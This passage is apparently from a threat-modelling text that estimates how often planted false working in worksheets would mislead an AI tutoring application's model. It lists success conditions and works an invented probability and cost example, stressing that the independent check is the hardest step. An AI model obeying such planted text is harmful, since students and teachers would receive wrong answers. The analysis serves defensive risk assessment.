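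5. The text works on the target model without a new search.
6. The total cost, including failed attempts, is less than the successes are worth to the attacker.
7. The wrong answer survives an independent check.

Some attackers can ignore one of these conditions. An attacker whose platform can send thousands of trial requests doesn't need transfer, but must pay for the requests. If nobody checks the answers, the last condition takes no effort to meet. A slowdown attack should leave the answer correct, so its third and seventh conditions have to refer to extra tokens and spending limits.

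All the conditions except cost multiply together. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that an attacker plants false working on worksheets and teachers upload 10,000 of them to a tutoring application.

| Condition | Share that passes | Worksheets left |
|---|---|---|
| The application passes the planted text to its model | 50% | 5,000 |
| The correct answer is unchanged | 90% | 4,500 |
| The text misleads the attacker's own model, beyond the baseline | 30% | 1,350 |
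| The same text also misleads the application's model | 50% | 675 |
| The teacher doesn't notice | 80% | 540 |
| The wrong answer survives an independent check | 25% | 135 |

The probability of success is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.35%, even though the attack misleads the attacker's own model 30% of the time. Without the independent check, it would be 5.4%. If the campaign costs £270, each undetected wrong answer costs the attacker £2, so the attack is profitable only if each one is worth more than £2 to the attacker.

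Each share has to be measured on the cases that passed the previous conditions, because errors that a teacher misses may also be harder for a check to catch. If the teacher misses 540 wrong answers and the check stops 40% of them, 324 remain. Using the check's 75% rate for all wrong answers would give only 135. Multiplying rates from separate studies could therefore make an attack look much less dangerous than it is.
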